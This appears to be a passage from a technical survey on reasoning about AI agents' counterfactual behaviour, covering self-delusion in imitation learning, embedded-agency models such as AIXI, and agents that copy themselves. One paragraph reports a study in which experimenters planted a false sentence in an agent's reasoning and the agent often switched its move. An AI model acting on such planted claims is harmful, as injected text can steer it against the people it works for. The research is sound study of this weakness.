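Many models rule this out by assumption. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, for example, the agent's memory changes only in response to observations, and the world changes only in response to actions. If the equations that encode these assumptions are right, an investigator can replace the agent without changing the equations for the world. A model of the buying agent needs a further connection, from the network to the cache.

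### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

The difference between 0.9 and 0.5 also matters when a model learns from logs and then starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, without being told where the prize was. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what was inside.

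The model predicts the expert's games very well. It gives each box probability 1/2 before the expert chooses. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert is always right. When the model plays the game itself by sampling its choice from the same probabilities, it picks a box at random but treats the pick as though an expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance of one is only 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

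Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and what comes back from the environment as ordinary evidence. After an action and its result, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The intervention removes $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence an expert's choice would have provided. The model can still learn from the results of its action.

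Without this correction, bad results may not fix a model's mistaken belief. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitating model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides by 3 the odds that machine 3 rather than, say, machine 1 is the best. But if the model counts its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by 6. The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.33, when it should have fallen to about 0.08.

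Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays for each method. When the model counted its choices as evidence, in one run it played machine 3 nineteen times, won five times, and never tried the best machine. In another it mostly played a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it played the best machine in at least eight of the last ten plays of every run. These six runs only illustrate the pattern, which the odds explain.

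Ortega and colleagues note that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it treats actions as inputs rather than evidence. The interaction formula in the first section does the same.

The remedy depends on knowing the causal order. If someone placed the prize only after seeing which box the model opened, the choice would affect where the prize is, and so would an intervention on the choice. The remedy also assumes that the action was independent of the hidden fact, as it is when a model picks a box at random. The buying agent's purchases aren't independent of the hidden fact, so treating one as an intervention would give 0.5 where 0.9 is right. Whether an agent's action is evidence about the hidden fact depends on how the agent produced it, and the history may not show that.

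Language models have a particular difficulty here because their own words and other people's words arrive as the same kind of token. Ortega and colleagues imagine an ordering assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, treats its own guess as information from someone who knows, and repeats it after the customer has said there are only tacos. They recommend treating a word generated by the model and the same word from another source as different symbols. With two possible words at each of three positions, there are then 64 possible histories instead of 8. If people add a model's output to its next round of training data, and the model learns from it as ordinary text, the training reinforces the earlier mistakes.

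Ortega and colleagues train a model to make the distinction by having it predict what the expert would do and then take its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the right action for that situation, and the training penalizes the model for giving that action too low a probability. The episode then continues from the model's action.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert, because a recording no longer applies once the model departs from it. The trainer also can't switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a collection of every possible sequence doesn't help.

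The difference between conditioning on a model's choice and intervening on it matters little if the observations already reveal the hidden fact. If the prize is visible through a glass box, for example, the choice adds no information about the prize, so both methods give the same answer.

### Agents built from predictive models

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure that doesn't require a hidden fact about the world. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. A model is trained on games by players who choose at random, then used as an agent by having it predict the next choice in games that end in a win.

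A random player opens with a diamond and goes on to win with probability $1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$, and opens with a heart and wins with probability $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Therefore

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The agent opens with a diamond only a third of the time, but when it does, it always plays two more diamonds, because no other continuation wins. It wins two thirds of its games, although it could win all of them.

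This is a reference class problem inside the model. The figure of 1/3 is correct for the winners in the training data, but the agent plays the later rounds better than the random players did. Its first move still suits a player who will probably make mistakes later. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. They stress that neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model will remove it, because the predictions about the training data are already accurate.

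One proposal is to retrain the model on its own games, so that the reference class for its probabilities gradually becomes the agent's own play. Repeating this, and conditioning on a win each time, provably leads in the limit to a policy that does as well as possible, provided that the original policy gives every action some chance. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

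Retraining also reduced self-delusion in one of Douglas and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small model to open a 15-switch padlock, using games played by experts who knew the code. Ten positions in the code were the same in every game and five varied, so the model could learn only the ten. Since the experts never needed a second try, the model predicted success after its own guesses too. The researchers measured how far these predictions were from the truth, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the error from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mostly removed false confidence and added little skill.

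In a second experiment, a model played noughts and crosses, moving first. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The measured incoherence fell after one round and then rose above its starting value. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. Both experiments used small models and simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work.

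*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an indirectly relevant test. The experimenters stopped an agent partway through its reasoning, added one sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed its second-choice move to be correct, and made it choose a move at once. Among 201 cases in which the second-choice move differed from the one the agent eventually made, the agent always switched to the second choice if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. Comparisons with neutral and supportive sentences suggest that the sentence's content made the difference, not just the extra text.

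Nobody had taken a second look at the grid, so the sentence contained no new observation. The experiment isn't a direct test of self-delusion, because an agent that usually reasons well has good grounds to act on its reasoning. But as an earlier section described, models more readily correct a false claim when it seems to come from a user or a tool. Together, the two results suggest that some models give their own words more weight than they should under Ortega and colleagues' account.

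### Whether one process lies behind the logs

A frequency over occasions also requires the occasions to come from one underlying process. For events that people only watch, Kolmogorov's extension theorem supports this assumption. The theorem starts from probability distributions for every finite set of times, such as the weather on Monday and Wednesday, or on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If these distributions are consistent, meaning that summing the three-day distribution over Tuesday's weather gives the two-day one, then under a mild technical condition there is a single process that yields them all.

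Milz, Sakuldee and colleagues (2018), in *Kolmogorov extension theorem for (quantum) causal modelling and general probabilistic theories*, explain why ignoring the records of an intervention doesn't show what would have happened without it. In one of their examples, a pharmacologist gives patients drugs on three consecutive days, according to their symptoms. She can't learn what would have happened without the second day's drugs by ignoring that day's records, because the patients still took the drugs.

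A shop shelf is an example of the same thing with simpler numbers. On Monday the shelf holds one lamp with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/2. Nobody restocks it, and the only customer is an agent that looks at the shelf every day and buys the lamp on Tuesday if it is there.

| Shelf on Monday and Wednesday | Three-day log with Tuesday crossed out | Agent does nothing on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
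| Lamp, lamp | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lamp, empty | 1/2 | 0 |
| Empty, empty | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The columns disagree because crossing out Tuesday's entry doesn't undo Tuesday's purchase. No single distribution over what the shelf holds can produce both.

Milz and colleagues fix this by making the interventions inputs to the description. Let $g$ be the agent's rule for Tuesday, so that if it finds the shelf in state $s$, it leaves it in state $g(s)$. Write 1 for a lamp and 0 for an empty shelf. Buying the lamp means $g(1) = g(0) = 0$, and doing nothing means $g(s) = s$. The observations on the three days then have the probabilities

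$$P(o_1, o_2, o_3 \mid g) = \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{if } o_2 = o_1 \text{ and } o_3 = g(o_2), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This one formula covers both columns. The new consistency condition is that inserting "do nothing" for Tuesday and then summing over $o_2$ gives the description for Monday and Wednesday alone. Milz and colleagues prove that if the descriptions for all finite sets of times agree in this way, a single underlying process yields them all. Without some such agreement, three points in time would need seven separate descriptions, one for each combination of times.

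Their main concern is quantum physics, where even a measurement usually disturbs what it measures. But the proof applies to any probabilistic theory with interventions, including the ordinary probabilities used to describe shops and software. The process may not be unique, but any alternatives give the same results in every finite experiment.

A log used for replay therefore records the environment together with one way of acting on it. When the agent changes, the rule that turns interventions into probabilities of observations can stay the same. That rule determines how likely each observation would be under the new agent, but not what would have happened in a particular run, as in Armstrong's two coin environments.

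Milz and colleagues also assume that the probabilities depend on what the experimenter does to the system and not on the wider procedure that action is part of. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption because the predictor responds to the agent's whole policy. Milz and colleagues say the proof could be adapted by adding the procedure to the inputs. An investigator would then need results for each policy as well as each action, and a single run provides a result for only one of each.

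### Inferring one agent's behavior from others

When nobody can reset the agent, related agents may still be available. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* shows how to use them in a two-gate example, where the question is what an unknown agent, seen taking a red reward, would have taken behind the other gate.

The researchers trained two other agents, one to collect red rewards and one to collect green, and simulated many runs to estimate how each type behaves. They gave the two types equal probability beforehand. This is the source of the 0.996 probability, given in the first section, that the unknown agent prefers red. The probability that it would also have taken red behind the other gate came out at 0.992, which is what one gets by allowing for a mistake about the type and for a slip by the agent:

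$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 \approx 0.992 .$$

The calculation keeps what the run revealed about the agent's type and samples everything else again. The result mixes two of the readings from the start of this section, because it depends on both frequencies in simulated runs and equal starting probabilities that express the researchers' uncertainty. Some of the 0.004 may also reflect their uncertainty, since they began by treating every outcome as equally likely and updated on a limited number of runs.

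The answer depends heavily on which agents are in the population. Suppose the population also included a third, equally common type that takes red behind the left gate and green behind the right. If the unknown agent took red behind the left gate, it is equally likely to be the red type or the new type. Ignoring slips, the chance that the same agent, with the same run, would have taken red behind the right gate falls from 0.992 to 0.5.

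Such a type is plausible. In the same work, the researchers trained one agent in a maze where the kind of floor always matched the side with the reward, and another in mazes where the two varied independently. In mazes where floor and reward matched, both agents went left at least 99% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the researchers placed the reward on the left regardless of the floor, the second agent still found it, but the first went left only 54% of the time because it was mostly following the floor. An investigator who had seen only the successful runs could have assigned both agents to the same class.

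The researchers accept that meaningful counterfactual claims about a particular agent require a suitable reference population. They also agree with Dawid that such claims can't be checked by experiment when no reset is possible. The method supports only a conditional claim: if this agent came from a population like this one, it would probably have done the same behind the other gate. For a deployed language model, the population can be unusually good, because an investigator can give the same input to other copies of the model. Those copies don't reproduce the people and websites the agent was dealing with, so the claim is more secure for the agent's next choice than for the rest of the run.

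An investigator can test the method on agents that can be reset. The investigator uses a single run to predict what each agent would choose behind the other gate, then resets the agent and checks what it chooses there. If the predictions hold up, it is still uncertain whether the agent that nobody can reset is similar enough to the others for the method to work on it.

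## Probabilistic models that place the agent inside its world

The crossed-out shop log in the previous section came from a model in which the agent's rule was an outside input. A model can instead include the agent, so that its choices are events in the same world as the stock and the weather. Such a model may not define what would follow from actions the agent never takes. Three questions help to compare these models: what the probabilities are defined on, whether actions not taken have defined consequences, and what a replay could hold fixed as "the same conditions".

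### An environment that answers every action

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent that stands entirely outside its environment. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If $K(e)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment $e$, AIXI's prediction is

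$$\xi(o_1 \dots o_t \,\|\, a_0 \dots a_{t-1}) = \sum_e 2^{-K(e)}\, e(o_1 \dots o_t \,\|\, a_0 \dots a_{t-1}).$$

A 10-bit environment gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 13-bit one gets an eighth of that. The double bar marks the actions as inputs.

Every $e$ in the sum must have a response to every sequence of actions, so replay is defined by construction. An investigator can replace the third action, keep $e$, and read off the probabilities of everything that follows. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the interaction ends there. Replaying under "the same conditions" means keeping the environment's program fixed and, for a pathwise replay, also the random bits it reads.

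The drawback is that AIXI's framework does not let anything in the environment change the agent's internal workings. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and never predicts them. An investigator replaying the robot would also have to say whether "it turned left" describes the robot's choice or its movement, but AIXI has one variable for both.

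Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, divides the task of doing better into two parts: inferring, from sensory data, a universe that contains and computes the agent, and learning to achieve goals in that universe. Wyeth thinks critics sometimes overstate AIXI's limits. In an example from Soares, an agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long computation that opens the box and yields ten prizes. The box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware heats up. AIXI has no concept of being computed by hardware, but Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn from experience which of them are followed by heat. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also grants that the separation between agent and environment is accurate for a program that plays chess.

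### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go to the opposite extreme and move the agent into the environment in two steps. They point out that AIXI on a real machine would compute forever and never act.

In the first step, the environment stores the agent's code and memory. The agent's current program outputs a proposed successor, and the environment determines which program the agent gets. Because the environment has access to the code, outcomes may depend on it. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

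In the second step, the environment also does the agent's computing. Let $m_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, including its code. Let $u$ be the value of a sequence of such contents and $\gamma_t$ the importance of step $t$. Then

$$V(m_1 \dots m_{t-1}) = \sum_{m_t} P(m_t \mid m_1 \dots m_{t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(m_1 \dots m_t) + V(m_1 \dots m_t)\bigr],$$

and the best agent is the initial program $m_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest $V(m_1)$. The formula has no policy and no actions. The only choice is that of $m_1$, which the programmers make, and Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

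In this model, a starting program has defined consequences. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of 10 by 10 cells and survives as long as a certain pattern in it, its "heart", stays intact. Other patterns may drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The square has $2^{100}$ possible starting contents, and for each one the rules determine whether the heart survives, given the cells outside. An investigator can therefore ask how a different starting program would have fared in the same surroundings.

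Changing something at step five is harder. The rules give a next grid for any grid, so the investigator can overwrite some cells and let the automaton continue, but by then it may be unclear which cells are the agent. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary may blur or disappear soon after the start, and that the heart may drift away from its original cells. If the investigator has only the probabilities of whole sequences and not the rules, those probabilities don't determine what would follow a pattern that the automaton would never have produced, because such a pattern has probability zero.

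Orseau and Ring concede that hiding the interaction loop makes it harder to reason about what the agent does, and that this may be a step backward for specialized AI systems. Their model does, however, cover agents that their surroundings can alter, deprive of computing power or destroy. That is a good reason to use it for comparing programs from the start of a run, but the model is little help to someone who wants to change a single decision.

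### A hidden state behind the action

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* keeps the actions but gives them causes in the world. A hidden state $s$, which the agent can't see, may influence both what the agent does and what it observes:

$$\mu(s, h_t) = \mu(s) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \mu(a_k \mid s, h_k)\; \mu(o_{k+1} \mid s, h_k, a_k).$$

The paper compares two theories of how to use this model. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, and causal decision theory intervenes on it. For a single step they predict

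$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(o \mid s, a), \qquad P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(o \mid s, a).$$

In one example, half of all agents carry a parasite that lowers their utility by 10 and makes them fond of cats. Someone hands an agent a kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility and has no effect on the infection. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy ones with probability 0.2.

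| How the value is calculated | Petting | Not petting |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | −7 | −2 |
| Causal theory | −4 | −5 |
| Replay of an infected agent | −9 | −10 |
| Replay of a healthy agent | 1 | 0 |

In a replay that restores the hidden state, petting comes out ahead by 1 whether or not the agent is infected, and the causal theory preserves that difference. The evidential figures compare agents that pet the kitten, 80% of which are infected, with agents that don't, 20% of which are infected. Both comparisons are correct, but only the causal one measures the effect of petting.

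When an agent acts over several steps, the evidential theory has two versions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Suppose that, before it meets any kitten, the agent can pay 4 to see a doctor who will cure any infection. It already expects to leave a kitten alone if it meets one. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence takes this expectation as a sign that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it doesn't go. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays.

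The causal theory doesn't divide in this way, because setting a later action by intervention gives no evidence about the parasite. The predicted next observation is therefore the same whether one intervenes on the next action or on the whole plan. This intervention sets each action directly at the time it is taken, unlike the earlier policy change in Newcomb's problem.

The paper judges the theories by their payoffs and accepts neither as final, because the causal theory gives lower payoffs in Newcomb's problem and the evidential theory gives lower payoffs in the kitten model. For replay, deciding what belongs in the hidden state is a more awkward problem. The kitten model could be rewritten without a prior infection, so that an agent falls ill by chance after the encounter, with probability 0.8 if it petted the kitten and 0.2 if it didn't. The logs would look the same. The evidential values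 wouldn't change, but the causal values would become −7 and −2, because there would no longer be a hidden state for the intervention to hold fixed. Replaying the encounter under "the same conditions" therefore includes restoring the infection in the original model, but not in the rewritten one, where no infection exists yet.

The paper calls it an open question how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. Often the answer depends on information outside the model. For example, a blood test before the kitten arrives would show which version is right, even though we couldn't determine this from any log of actions and outcomes.

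### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues use a single distribution $\rho$ over whole sequences of actions and observations. They call such a distribution a universe, because it describes the agent and its environment together. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it averages over many candidates $\rho_i$ with weights $w_i$. When it takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weights change:

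$$w_i(h, a) = w_i(h)\,\frac{\rho_i(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}.$$

The next observation changes them in the same way. The agent's own action is therefore evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose our agent believes with probability $p$ that its opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise that the opponent chooses by tossing a coin. Suppose also that its choice is no evidence about which of these is true. Cooperating is then worth $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, and defecting is worth $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. The agent cooperates if $p$ is above one half. A causal reasoner would defect whatever $p$ is, because its choice has no effect on the opponent's.

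Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely an agent's beliefs about itself are tied to its beliefs about its environment. For a policy $\lambda$ and an environment $e$, the measure is

$$\log_2 \frac{w(\lambda, e)}{w(\lambda)\,w(e)} .$$

If two agents run on the same base model, which is equally likely to be either of two models, the pointwise mutual information between their models is $\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1$ bit. If the pointwise mutual information is zero for every pair of hypotheses about the agent and its environment, the agent behaves exactly as one that keeps separate beliefs about the two.

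In this model, an investigator can't change the agent while keeping the universe fixed, because the agent's policy is part of the universe. Meulemans and colleagues note that even changing the agent's planning method or initial beliefs produces a different universe. The investigator must first split the universe into a policy and an environment, and keep only the environment. That split is unique only if every action has nonzero probability after every history.

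AIXI can't predict itself, because no program of the kind it considers can compute what AIXI does. Wyeth asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act, and makes self-prediction possible with a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The questions have the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $q$?" If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

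The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, that probability would be 0, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability is exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

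With such an oracle supplying the joint distribution $\xi$, Wyeth's agent chooses only its current action and predicts the rest of its behavior:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\Bigl[\,\sum_{k > t} \gamma_k\, r_k \;\Big|\; h_t, a\Bigr],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward that arrives with observation $o_k$ and $\gamma_k$ is its weight. This agent can learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, and stay out of them.

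It may also distrust itself without good reason. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.8 chance that it will choose to swim once it is in the water, it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum. An investigator who restored the agent and pushed it in would see it swim, so the replay question has a definite answer even though the agent's own model is wrong about it.

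An agent that planned every step in advance would jump, but it couldn't account for the chance that something else will control its later actions. Wyeth sees this as a trade-off. He offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in its future choices acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken because such an agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't expect to take.

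A more general worry is that nothing inside a computable universe has unlimited computing power, so this may be, in Wyeth's phrase, a "theory of nothing". He answers that some problems of embedded agents, such as damage to their code, have little to do with computing limits. Meulemans and colleagues face the same worry. Their idealized agents are incomputable, their guarantees require all agents to share one oracle, and any version that runs on a real computer will probably leave the true universe out of its hypotheses.

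### Actions with probability zero

The models leave different things undefined.

| Model | What carries the probabilities | What has defined consequences | What a replay can hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The environment's responses to actions | Every sequence of actions | The environment's program |
| Orseau and Ring | Successive contents of the agent's memory | Every starting program up to the length limit | The rest of the world at the start |
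| *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* | Hidden state, actions and observations together | Every action with positive probability in each hidden state | The hidden state |
| Meulemans and colleagues; Wyeth | Whole sequences of actions and observations | Every action with positive probability | The environment, once split from the policy |

Suppose a universe contains an agent that always opens the left of two doors and finds a lamp. The joint distribution gives "left, lamp" probability 1 and everything else probability 0. The chance of a lamp behind the right door is then

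$$P(\text{lamp} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(\text{right, lamp})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A world with a lamp behind the right door and a world with nothing there have the same joint distribution, so even perfect knowledge of that distribution can't distinguish them. AIXI represents them as different environments, because each environment separately specifies what happens when the agent opens the right door.

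Conditioning on an action is undefined if the action has probability zero, so all the models that condition on actions rule this out in some way. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* requires every action to have positive probability in every hidden state. Meulemans and colleagues require every history to have positive probability, which they can ensure by adding one universe where everything happens at random. Wyeth's oracle-based prior gives every finite history positive probability.

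We can test this repair by giving the left-door universe a weight of 0.99 and a random universe the remaining 0.01. In the random universe, the agent picks a door at random and each door hides a lamp half the time, independently of everything else. The agent now opens the right door with probability 0.005, so the division is defined. But the agent can open the right door only in the random universe, so the predicted chance of a lamp there is 1/2, whatever is behind the door. It would still be 1/2 if the random universe had a weight of one in a million. Opening the left door for years would not change this prediction, because what the agent sees there is informative only about universes that opening the right door would rule out.

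A richer set of hypotheses can improve the prediction. If 0.05 of the weight is moved to a universe in which lamps are behind both doors and the agent opens the right one a tenth of the time, that universe and the random one become equally likely explanations of a right-door choice. The predicted chance of a lamp rises to 0.75, which is more accurate if there is a lamp, but it still comes from the weights that somebody chose at the start.

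Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are initial beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response. The agent may believe, for example, that departing from its policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It therefore never departs from the policy and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. Their theorem that predictions become accurate doesn't guarantee a correction, because it covers only histories that the true universe can produce.

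**Forced exploration.** If something occasionally makes the agent take each action, the consequences of every action can be observed. Wyeth assumes that outside interference gives each action a fixed minimum chance at every step, and shows that his agent's predictions then become accurate for every action. He admits that he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate" with this assumption.

Exploration works well in the door example, where one look behind the right door answers the question, but it works badly for long departures from habit. If each unusual step has a chance of 0.01, five particular unusual steps in a row occur once in ten billion attempts. Meulemans and colleagues add that random exploration can permanently disable an agent. As discussed earlier for Newcomblike environments, the environment may also respond differently to a rare accident than to a settled habit. As with any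 later trial on a live environment, looking behind the door tomorrow may not show what was there yesterday.

**Intervening instead of conditioning.** An intervention removes the action's zero probability from the formula but keeps $P(o \mid s, a)$, the chance of each observation given the hidden state and the action. If the modeller calculates that chance from the joint distribution, it is still $0/0$ for the right door. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* points out that an intervention is defined only after someone has specified a causal graph, with a mechanism for each variable. The modeller therefore has to learn what happens at the right door from another source, such as a plan of the building or the code of a simulator. The model then again has an environment that defines a response to every action, as AIXI's does.

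Meulemans and colleagues object that intervention is artificial for an embedded agent. Its decisions are part of how the universe unfolds, and treating them as if an outside force set them throws away evidence about similar agents. This objection is reasonable when the agent uses interventions in its own deliberation, but it has less force against a replay, because the investigator who restarts the agent and makes it open the right door is an outside force. An agent facing its twin may do well to treat its choice as evidence about the twin, but an investigator who forces that choice learns nothing about the twin by forcing it.

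### When there is more than one of the agent

The formulas for AIXI, the hidden-state model and the self-predicting agents each describe a single sequence of actions and observations. If someone copies a running agent, one history has two continuations. Suppose an agent planning a trip is copied after step three, and one copy books a hotel while the other cancels the trip. The question "What would this agent have done if the hotel had been cheaper?" may then have two correct answers.

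An investigator can sometimes fix this by naming the copy, such as "the copy on machine 2". This works if the change comes after the split. If the change comes before it, the new run may contain no split, or it may contain three copies on other machines, and nothing may determine which of the three corresponds to the one on machine 2, as with the customers in the queue.

The answer to a question about a typical copy can depend on when one counts the copies. Suppose a new program spends an hour setting up and then works. For every hour it works, it launches one new program, which inherits all its memories and has to set itself up. After one hour there is one working program. After two hours there are two programs, one that remembers continuing its work at the first split and one that remembers being launched there.

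| Hours since the start | Programs in existence | Share that remember carrying on at the first split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5/8 |

The share keeps changing after the second hour, even though nothing about the first split does. No single probability distribution over histories fits all the rows, because the consistency condition from the previous section requires the probabilities of the three-hour histories to add up to those of the two-hour histories. Here they add up to 2/3, while the two-hour count gives 1/2. Recording each program's full memory doesn't help, since these programs already remember everything.

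In this example the share settles at about 0.618, so a program that appears late enough could treat that as the probability. When agents can choose their actions, there can be no single share to use. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and then follows one of two policies, copying itself only if the coin landed heads or only if it landed tails. Over many runs, two thirds of the agents that exist afterwards remember heads under the first policy, and one third under the second. The frequency of a past event among the agents therefore depends on what they do later, even though their actions have no effect on the coin.

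An investigator can avoid the problem by counting runs, since heads comes up in half of them under both policies. Another solution is to give each copy half the weight of the program it came from. The coin's probability is then 1/2 again, and the programs that carried on at the first split keep a combined weight of 1/2 at every hour. These weights give probabilities for one line of descent, chosen at random at each split. They don't give the share of running programs that hold a certain memory, which an operator might need to know how many will act on it.

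Anyone who collects logs from agents that can copy themselves has to make this choice, even without meaning to. If each surviving copy submits its own log, the pooled logs count the same coin toss once for every copy that remembers it. The investigator would see heads in two thirds of the logs and might conclude the coin was biased.
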